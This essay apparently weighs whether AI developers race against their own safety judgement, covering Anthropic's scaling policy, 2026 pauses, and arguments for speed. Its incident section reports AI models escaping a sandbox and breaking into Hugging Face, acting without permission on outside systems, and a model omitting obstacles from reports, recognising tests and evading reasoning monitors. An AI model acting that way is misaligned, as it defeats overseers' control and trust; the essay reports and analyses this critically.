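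Anthropic's policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is largest for AI that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic thinks any developer of such a system should make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises stronger security and monitoring, plus outside review, but says it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced on its own. It has therefore described a standard it considers necessary for the industry and said in advance that it might not meet it.

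Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until it is at least as safe as they are. Neither commitment applies when a careless rival is close behind, although the pressure to cut safety is strongest then.

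These rules may already matter, since "highly capable" refers to the two-years-in-one threshold that Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has passed.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises from AI developers worthless. Anthropic can reply that it changed the rule openly, and that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while careless rivals continued. It also added a requirement to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. If it justifies going ahead partly because rivals would create the danger anyway, it has to explain this in the report. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, have to approve.

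I think the reply has some merit, because a weaker promise that a company keeps is more useful than a strong one it abandons under pressure.

A promise to pause is useful because it binds a company even when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it could be tested in this way. Competition led Anthropic to give up a safety rule, but the company is not known to have trained or released any model in breach of the rule while it was in force.

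### What the companies stopped in 2026

Most of the evidence against the charge comes from the second half of 2026. In July, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment through a software vulnerability and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual guardrails because it expected them to stay inside the test environment, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had taken unsanctioned actions on outside systems. Both companies then stopped some of their work.

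| What stopped | When | What had happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of its latest models for deployment | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI started its largest planned training run on 28 August |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Its models had acted without permission on outside systems | Anthropic tightened its evaluation rules |
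| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model in training had reached an outside chatbot | Training resumed without internet access |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced in late September | The model fell short in OpenAI's own tests | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

OpenAI described the August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

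OpenAI ended its September pause after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During its security review, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. That is a fairly modest assurance, since it doesn't rule out routes that take more effort.

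OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it now cuts whole training clusters off from the internet and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It also monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. Constantin puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of compute, a substantial amount in an industry that competes for computing power.

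OpenAI accepted these costs without waiting for its rivals to do the same, so competitive pressure doesn't always override a company's safety judgement. The interruptions were short, though. Eleven days is about 3% of a year, and OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra within two months of announcing that it would hold the model back. A company can pause for that long without losing its competitive position.

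### Did it take an accident?

All four interruptions came after the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests that the companies were responding to accidents rather than to the risks they had already identified. This isn't necessarily a fault, because accidents provide evidence, and a company that learns its sandbox leaks should change its plans.

But OpenAI had anticipated this kind of accident. In its 2025 framework, it warned that models with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might get past its sandboxes and monitoring. That could undermine its ability to manage every other risk. After July, it reduced the connections models might use to reach the internet, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard reported that OpenAI's testing agents later found vulnerabilities in almost every one of those services. OpenAI could have run the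 same search earlier.

None of this shows that competition caused the delay. OpenAI may have kept the connections because engineers found them useful, or because it overestimated its defences. A company under less pressure might have checked sooner, but no public document shows anyone at OpenAI deciding to skip the check to keep up with a rival.

The GPT-6.1 Astra decision fits the accident explanation least well. OpenAI said that the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It found these problems in its own tests and gave up a planned release. But it announced the decision about a week after the September escape, during what Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026)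 describes as a broader industry push to slow down. To strengthen security, Anthropic also delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*. It hasn't tied that delay to a particular accident.

The pauses don't require much altruism either. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that care only about profit slow down when they think the hazard is high enough, and an accident can raise their estimate. The July and September escapes killed nobody, and the companies had time to respond. But if the first serious accident were a catastrophe, pausing afterwards would be too late to prevent it.

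### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, is harder to judge. It came out days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, and OpenAI advertised that Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost, Bloomberg reported. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, and it was the company's first public release to reach High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

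In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz goes through the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

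The omissions are awkward for OpenAI, because it had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly over how that model reported its work to users. Less than two months later, it released GPT-6.2, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra on at least one measure of honest reporting. The two models' reporting problems may not be the same, and GPT-6.2 may still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1 Astra.

Mowshowitz doubts that the extra monitoring and checks would be enough when they mattered most. OpenAI evidently judged them sufficient, so the release doesn't show that it acted against its own judgement. Competition could have affected that judgement by changing what OpenAI was willing to accept. The timing is consistent with this, but also with OpenAI spending two months fixing a problem and then releasing the result.

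In 2025, OpenAI had also said that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the framework in August, when Astra was approaching that level. If it didn't finish before releasing a Critical model, it missed its expectation, though an expectation is weaker than a commitment.

Self-improvement may provide a clearer test, because OpenAI has stated its judgement before it is commercially tempted to go ahead. OpenAI has written that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Its framework rates a model that can fully automate AI research as Critical, and OpenAI would then have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

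### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that companies must improve AI capabilities more slowly, but that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed the same day and added that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

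Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these on its own. The other two need partners, which is consistent with the company's argument in February that it couldn't bear the burden of restraint alone.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, posted "Dario is right". ANI reported both replies in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), and neither included a limit on the pace of development.

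Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI also held back a model without an agreement, which lends his argument some support. But the case for coordination rests on what a company gives up when it slows its research while its rivals continue, which is much more than it gives up by delaying one product for a few weeks.

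Amodei's essay may be the closest thing in this debate to an admission that a company has gone ahead against its own safety judgement. He heads Anthropic, a frontier developer, and said that the industry was moving too fast, yet his company kept developing AI. His proposal for coordination implies that competition is part of the reason. But he called for slower progress, not a halt, so continued training doesn't contradict him. To judge whether Anthropic has slowed down, outsiders would need to know how fast it would otherwise have moved, which the company hasn't published.

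On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on the company's pretraining progress and called for "common limits" across the industry. Developers would go beyond those limits only once they understood their models' behaviour well enough. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't commit OpenAI to stop. On 23 November, the company began rolling out another version of GPT-6.2 Sol, a sibling of Astra.

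### Whose judgement counts?

So far, "the company's judgement" has meant its official one, but some employees may disagree with it. In late November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that more than two dozen sources saw a dangerously widening gap between AI's power and human control. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal or stop training new ones. Others thought the companies could fix the problems. Some feared that executives would put profits before safety, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

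Two dozen anonymous sources can't show what most employees think, and worried employees have more reason to call a reporter. In response to the sources, OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back a release even at a commercial cost, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Neither company has announced a general halt.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows why employees' views matter in judging whether a company went ahead against its own safety judgement. Boeing developed the aircraft to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and gave it software called MCAS that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would react within four seconds. It also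 had a financial reason to avoid requiring simulator training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the MAX needed it. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded in its 2020 final report on the Boeing 737 MAX that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. Before the crashes, Boeing's official position was that the plane was safe, so anyone who compared its public statements with its actions in 2017 would have found no conflict. The contrary evidence was inside the company, and much of it became public only when investigators obtained internal records.

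The comparison fits AI poorly in several ways. Aviation had detailed safety standards, so investigators could show where Boeing's analysis fell short, and regulators could ground the plane. Frontier AI has no standards or regulatory powers as settled as these. A defective MAX posed no danger to Airbus, but a catastrophe caused by one AI developer could harm all of them, which gives them a reason to want common limits. Boeing reassured the public and defended the MAX after the first crash. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have been warning the public about AI, and OpenAI paused training after incidents in which nobody died.

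The charge is similarly hard to prove from outside the companies. The public record contains no confirmed case in which OpenAI or Anthropic judged a particular model too dangerous and then went ahead with it because of a rival. If such a case exists, the evidence is probably in documents like the recommendations of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the leadership's replies to them.

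## Why do some people and governments favour speed while accepting that the risk is real?

Some people who favour speed have published their reasons. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He also dismisses the idea that AI might kill everyone, so his support for speed is easy to understand. It is more puzzling that some people think AI might kill everyone and still want to hurry.

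Those who favour speed despite the risk make four main arguments. Two are that someone less careful will build the technology anyway and that a hostile state must not get it first, which would no longer apply if every rival agreed to stop. The other two are that people will die during a delay whom AI could have saved, and that faster progress can shorten the dangerous period. These would apply even to a developer with no competitors.

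### If we don't, someone worse will

Anthropic reasoned this way when it dropped its promise to pause. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) also warns that a pause might drive AI work underground, or towards less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the best people at every kind of thinking. Several of these projects had leaders who dismissed safety concerns.

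A careless rival isn't enough to justify joining the race to build advanced AI. Suppose a careless developer, left alone, would build an AI with a 15% chance of disaster, and a careful one could build it with a 5% chance. If the careful one joins and wins half the time, the average risk falls to 10%. But joining also intensifies the race. If both hurry, and the careful developer's risk rises to 9% and the careless one's to 22%, the average is 15.5%, slightly higher than if the careful developer had stayed out.

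A careful developer that builds a dangerous model first may also directly help careless rivals get one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that catching up is easier than leading, partly because a rival can train its own model on the leader's outputs. A rival state could also steal the model. Experts generally rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.

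The argument works best for a developer that gets ahead and then pauses, using its lead to work on safety. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He also notes that leads now last only a few months.

### Keeping ahead of a rival state

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national race in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He also thought a healthy lead would make AI safer, because the United States could give up part of it to spend longer on alignment.

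Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind this view: AGI is feasible soon; a country that controls it alone gets a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else; each nation's security depends on who gets that advantage; and some rival is already racing or will start to.

They set out the choice as a game between two countries. The numbers only rank the outcomes, from one country's point of view:

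| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, according to its supporters | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's corrections | 3 | 1 |

Given the values supporters assign to each outcome, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a two-sided race because it makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Aligning AI with its makers' intentions would address only one of the five kinds they list. A dictator could still misuse an obedient AI, a frightened rival could start a war, a series of AI-driven shocks could bring down institutions, or people could gradually hand control to machines.

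A lead in AI might not let a country dominate others, which reduces the value of racing alone. A country slightly behind may still be able to defend itself, and it can steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. Systems that rapidly improve themselves could produce a bigger lead, but they would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI.

These corrections don't defeat the case for racing on their own. In the bottom row of the table, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. What matters is whether one country's choice changes the other's. Taking the numbers literally for a moment, let *a* be the chance that the rival holds back if we do, and *b* the chance that it holds back if we race. Holding back is then worth 3*a* and racing is worth 1 + 2*b*, so restraint is better when

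3*a* > 1 + 2*b*.

If a rival would hold back 20% of the time against a country that races, restraint is the better choice only if the rival would hold back at least 47% of the time against a country that shows restraint. If a country's choice doesn't affect what the rival does, restraint is never the better choice.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on this influence. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, because they think no such rival exists. They also expect cooperation to bring benefits of its own, such as shared safety research, which would raise the value of mutual restraint above 3.

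Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. People can start a race by believing that one is inevitable. When one government announces that it must win, the other has reason to think that it must too, and any offer to cooperate looks like a trick.

The more a country would gain by being first to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, the more reason its rival has to stop it. Rendall and colleagues think that for Aschenbrenner's plan to work, the United States must reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then intimidate or disarm China, a nuclear power, without unacceptable losses. They see reasons to doubt that either country would start a war over AI, since officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons.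 But much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, so an AI race would worsen the existing dispute over the island. They also point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator inside the United States.

### What Washington and Beijing say

In its 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, the Trump administration wrote that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" and promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". In February that year, Vice-President JD Vance had told the Paris AI summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

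Trump kept to this position after Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026. Rendall and colleagues quote his response: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI. The Associated Press reported both remarks in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

The administration partly accepts that the risk is real. Its Action Plan includes research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and tests of frontier models for national-security dangers. Rendall and colleagues write that the administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned, which is a bit harsh on the plan but fits the president's remarks.

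The US government hasn't always acted as if everything depended on beating China. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington isn't consistently racing. A government that thought a Chinese lead would end the free world would be unlikely to allow these sales.

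China also wants to lead, but its government uses different language. In 2017 its State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and warned against AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. When the two governments agreed to hold talks in September 2026, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

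ÓhÉigeartaigh has since examined the claim that China is racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from policies that favour speed. Neither the US nor China has imposed the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly observed in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models for anyone to download.

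This is decent evidence that China had no open crash programme, but it can't rule out a secret one, because a government hiding a superintelligence project would also talk about cooperation. China's position can also change, and American officials give Beijing a reason to race when they keep announcing that there is one.

### Why smaller countries want speed too

Several countries that can't win the AI race have favoured speed, even though they might seem to have good reason to call for a slower race. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan (2025) set out to make the country "an AI maker, not an AI taker". India's AI governance guidelines (November 2025) include the principle "Innovation over Restraint". At the Paris summit, Emmanuel Macron promoted €109 billion of planned investment in French AI.

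A country that accepts that the risk is real may still have little incentive to stop on its own. Suppose it does 2% of the world's frontier AI development and the total risk is 10%. If it stopped completely, it might reduce the risk to 9.8%, and only if none of the work moved abroad. It would share that small benefit with everyone else, but it alone would lose the jobs and tax revenue and become more dependent on American or Chinese systems.

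Poorer countries have another reason to favour speed. Bostrom argues that people who are sick, old or poor should generally want advanced AI sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A government whose citizens die of treatable diseases may reasonably accept more risk than a rich country such as Switzerland would.

Smaller powers do not necessarily want a race to superintelligence. They mostly promote investment and the use of AI in ordinary businesses and public services, which a cap on the most capable models might barely affect. A few also have much more influence than their size suggests. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could do more to slow the development of the most capable models than many larger countries.

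### The race against a German bomb

The United States has raced against a rival's superweapon before. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany might be able to build an atomic bomb, and fear of a German bomb led many physicists to join the Manhattan Project. They had good reason to worry, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission and Germany still had first-rate physicists. But in 1942 the German authorities concluded that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war and kept the project small. In November 1944, the Allied intelligence team Alsos found papers in Strasbourg that showed how far behind Germany was.

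The Manhattan Project carried on after the German threat had gone. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined because of that threat, left at the end of 1944 when he learned it was over, but hardly anyone followed him. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, later testified that its staff had never worked harder to speed up the project than after Germany's surrender in May 1945. The United States tested a bomb that July and dropped two on Japan in August.

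Rotblat described his colleagues' reasons for staying in a 1985 essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The most common was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He also recalled General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

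The war with Japan makes this a less clear example of a race that continued after its original reason was gone. American planners had discussed Japanese targets as early as 1943, and ending a war is a serious purpose, whatever one thinks of the bombings. But it is a different purpose from keeping the bomb out of Hitler's hands, and the change should have prompted a new decision about whether to continue. Most of the people involved never made that decision. By then the project had factories, a budget and thousands of people who were close to finishing something extraordinary.

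An AI race could continue after the reason for it has gone, in the same way. If the US government learned that China had no superintelligence project, American companies would still have data centres and investors, and they would still be competing with each other. A government that races because of a rival could guard against this by deciding in advance what evidence about the rival would make it slow down.

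### The deaths that come from waiting

One argument for speed is that people will die during a delay whom superintelligence could have saved. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. A treaty with China would not answer this argument, because the deaths would continue while development slowed.

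His simplest calculation counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching now gives them a longer expected life than never launching if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone. That holds for any risk below 97%.

The cutoff depends heavily on how much AI benefits people. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, it drops to 33% if AI adds only 20 years to people's lives. It also drops if people care less about the distant future, falling from 97% to about 44% with a 3% yearly discount on future years of life.

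But hardly anyone has to choose between launching now and never. The practical question is whether to wait another year. About 60 million people die each year out of 8.2 billion, or 0.73%. If AI would end all those deaths, a year's delay has to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to save as many living people as it costs. (The figure is slightly lower if AI is very risky, because some of the people who die waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway. At a 20% risk it is about 0.6 points.)

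The break-even changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | How much a year's delay must cut extinction risk |
|---|---|
| AI ends all deaths, and only living people count | 0.73 percentage points |
| AI ends one death in ten, and only living people count | 0.07 points |
| AI ends all deaths, and 100 billion future people also count | 0.06 points |
| AI ends all deaths, and 10 trillion future people also count | 0.0006 points |

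If AI starts with a 10% chance of killing everyone and a year's delay for safety work removes a tenth of that risk, the delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, which passes even the strictest test in the table. If the starting risk is 2%, a one-tenth cut is only 0.2 points, which fails the strictest test but passes the others.

Bostrom's timing model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which produces the right average of 40 remaining years. But in a population of 8.2 billion, that rate means about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the number he cites. The model's figure is too high because most people die late in life.

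This has a large effect on some of his results. His formula for the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the starting risk, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, he gets a delay of about eight months. With today's death rate of roughly 0.75% in place of 2.5%, the formula gives about 11 years. The true figure is probably closer to ten, because the people alive today will die at a rising rate as they age. At the same rate of safety progress, Bostrom's numbers favour an immediate launch at any risk below about 19%. With the real death rate, that falls to about 6%.

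Whether future people count matters even more. In 2003 Bostrom showed that very long delays can be worthwhile, in theory, if they reduce existential risk and future generations count. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, deliberately leaves them out. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom appears to have replied that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach.

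Readers have still taken the paper as a call for speed. In *Import AI 445*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summed it up as "we should go for it", though he noted that a pause might make sense at the very end. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom called it accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

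The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A heart patient chooses her own operation, whereas a few companies would be imposing the risks of advanced AI on everyone, including young people who have time to wait for it to become safer. Bostrom accepts that the young and healthy should generally prefer a later date, but he thinks giving priority to the worst-off still favours speed overall.

Even in Bostrom's own models, a pause is often the best choice. Once a developer has a system capable of AGI, he expects safety work to go quickly for a while, because researchers can study the actual system. He therefore suggests an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving fast towards AGI and then waiting, usually for months or a few years, before full deployment.

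But racing makes the second half of this plan harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use to a developer that can't stop when a model fails them. A developer that hurries towards AGI because it fears its rivals will probably fear them just as much when the time comes to pause. Racing also gives researchers less time to learn from each model before a stronger one replaces it.

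### Getting through the dangerous period faster

The argument that speed can make us safer comes from economics. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) distinguish two kinds of risk, which Goff (2025) explains. A state risk lasts as long as society stays at a given level of technology, such as the risk of living with engineered viruses but without good vaccines against them. A transition risk comes from inventing a new technology and disappears once that technology is established. The chance that the first superintelligence escapes control is mostly a transition risk.

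Faster progress reduces state risk because people spend less time at each dangerous level. Suppose society faces a 0.2% yearly chance of catastrophe for 50 years, until a new technology ends the danger. The total state risk is about 9.5%. If progress is twice as fast, the period lasts 25 years and the risk is about 4.9%.

If the new technology also carries a 10% transition risk whenever it arrives, going faster cuts the total risk from about 19% to 14%. But if hurrying raises the transition risk to 16%, the total is 20%, which is higher than if we had gone slower. In this example, speed stops helping once hurrying raises the transition risk above about 14%.

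Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth can increase risk. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they explain that merely running the same risky experiments sooner leaves the total transition risk, the risk from the experiments themselves, unchanged. Faster growth increases that risk if the danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experiments. There is then a limit to how fast it is safe to go, but standing still is never safest as long as there is any state risk, the risk that builds up over time at a given level of technology.

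Their second reason for optimism is that people are willing to give up more for safety as they get richer, because an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them. Risk could therefore rise at first and fall later, and faster growth would bring the safer period sooner. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk "is typically positive and may easily be high".

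Some people read this as support for accelerating AI. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, presents the research under the heading "Why faster may be safer". But applying it to an AI race has at least two problems. One of the exceptions that Trammell and Aschenbrenner name is when speed adds directly to transition risk, and a race is a good example. The philosopher David Thorstad also objects that the 2020 version, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone, ties risk to how much people consume, when the worst dangers probably come from technology itself. If so, according to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the model gives no strong reason to expect wealth to reduce them.

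The case for speed also depends on how much state risk AI could remove. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, guessed in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity has a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, and put the chance of one from AI at 1 in 10. That leaves a risk from other sources of about 7% a century, or 0.07 percentage points a year. If safe superintelligence would eliminate all of that remaining risk, waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the AI risk by more than about 0.07 points. This threshold is a tenth of the break-even for saving living people, so on these numbers the case for hurrying is much weaker when the only goal is the survival of the species.

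The economic case for speed remains because progress on safety eventually slows. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept greater risks than this, so giving them better safety techniques may not always make everyone safer.

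Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 result also concerns "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which every technology speeds up together, including those that protect people. Racing to AGI instead speeds up one technology ahead of the rest. A government that took their argument seriously would try to accelerate vaccines, cyber defence and AI safety research at least as much as AI models.

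## Do warnings that do not come true weaken later ones?

Most arguments for slowing AI down start with a warning. People have been giving these warnings for years, and AI hasn't yet caused a catastrophe. In December 2024 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems, the world didn't end, and people were starting to discount the predictions.

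People who accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf usually mean only that the advocates raised an alarm and nothing happened, whereas the boy in Aesop's fable was lying. A warning that doesn't come true is a false alarm, but not necessarily alarmism. For some warnings, it is also too early to judge. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, predicted in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can show that he was wrong until 2043.

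### When a false alarm is worth giving

Suppose an unexpected wolf attack costs a village 100 times as much as turning out for a wolf that isn't there. If a warning would prevent the attack, and the shepherd puts the chance of a wolf at *p*, he should warn when

100 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*),

which means whenever *p* is above 1/101, or about 1%. A shepherd who knows the odds and warns at exactly 1% will be wrong 99 times out of 100, and the village will still do slightly better than if he had kept quiet.

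This calculation leaves out trust. Suppose a false alarm makes people five percentage points less likely to heed a later warning, and that warning has a 20% chance of being right. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.20 × 100 = 1, the same as the loss from the wasted trip. The total loss from a false alarm is then 2, and the threshold for warning rises to 2/102, or about 2%.

That threshold is still low, but it rises sharply if people remember false alarms for a long time. If one false alarm weakened ten later warnings by the same amount, it would do 11 units of harm, and the shepherd should keep quiet when the chance of a wolf is below about 10%.

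The villagers may also have less to lose than the shepherd. If an attack is only 10 times as bad for a neighbour as a wasted trip, she should ignore any warning with less than about a 9% chance of being right. If the shepherd keeps warning her when the chance is only 2%, she will stay at home. He may think that she has stopped trusting him, even though she still believes what he says.

A false alarm should barely reduce your trust in a forecaster unless it is one of many. Suppose she puts the chance of disaster at 10% each time she warns, and you think it equally likely that she is right and that the true chance is only 1%. Your confidence that she is right should fall from 50% to 48% after one false alarm, and to 28% after ten in a row.

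### Tornado warnings

The best evidence on whether people discount warnings after false alarms comes from weather warnings. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) examined casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. When that share was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how much areas typically differ), deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries were 14% to 32% higher.

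The effect is large, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and didn't observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Storms in some places may be hard to forecast, which could produce both more false alarms and more deaths even if everyone took every warning seriously.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by phone within about a month of one of 17 severe weather events and asked what they had done. People were less likely to have protected themselves where a higher share of local warnings in recent years had been false alarms. The regressions imply that a share ten percentage points higher goes with about 18% lower odds of taking any action, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

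People didn't seem to have noticed the false alarms. About 65% of respondents rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most of these areas more than half of all warnings were false. Their impression of the frequency also didn't predict what they did. The cry-wolf effect is supposed to work through experience, so either people are affected by past false alarms without being able to say how common they were, or the counties differed in some other way. Each event also had only one false-alarm ratio, so the study is closer to a comparison of 17 places than of 804 people. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result, and only 11% of the households they tried to survey took part.

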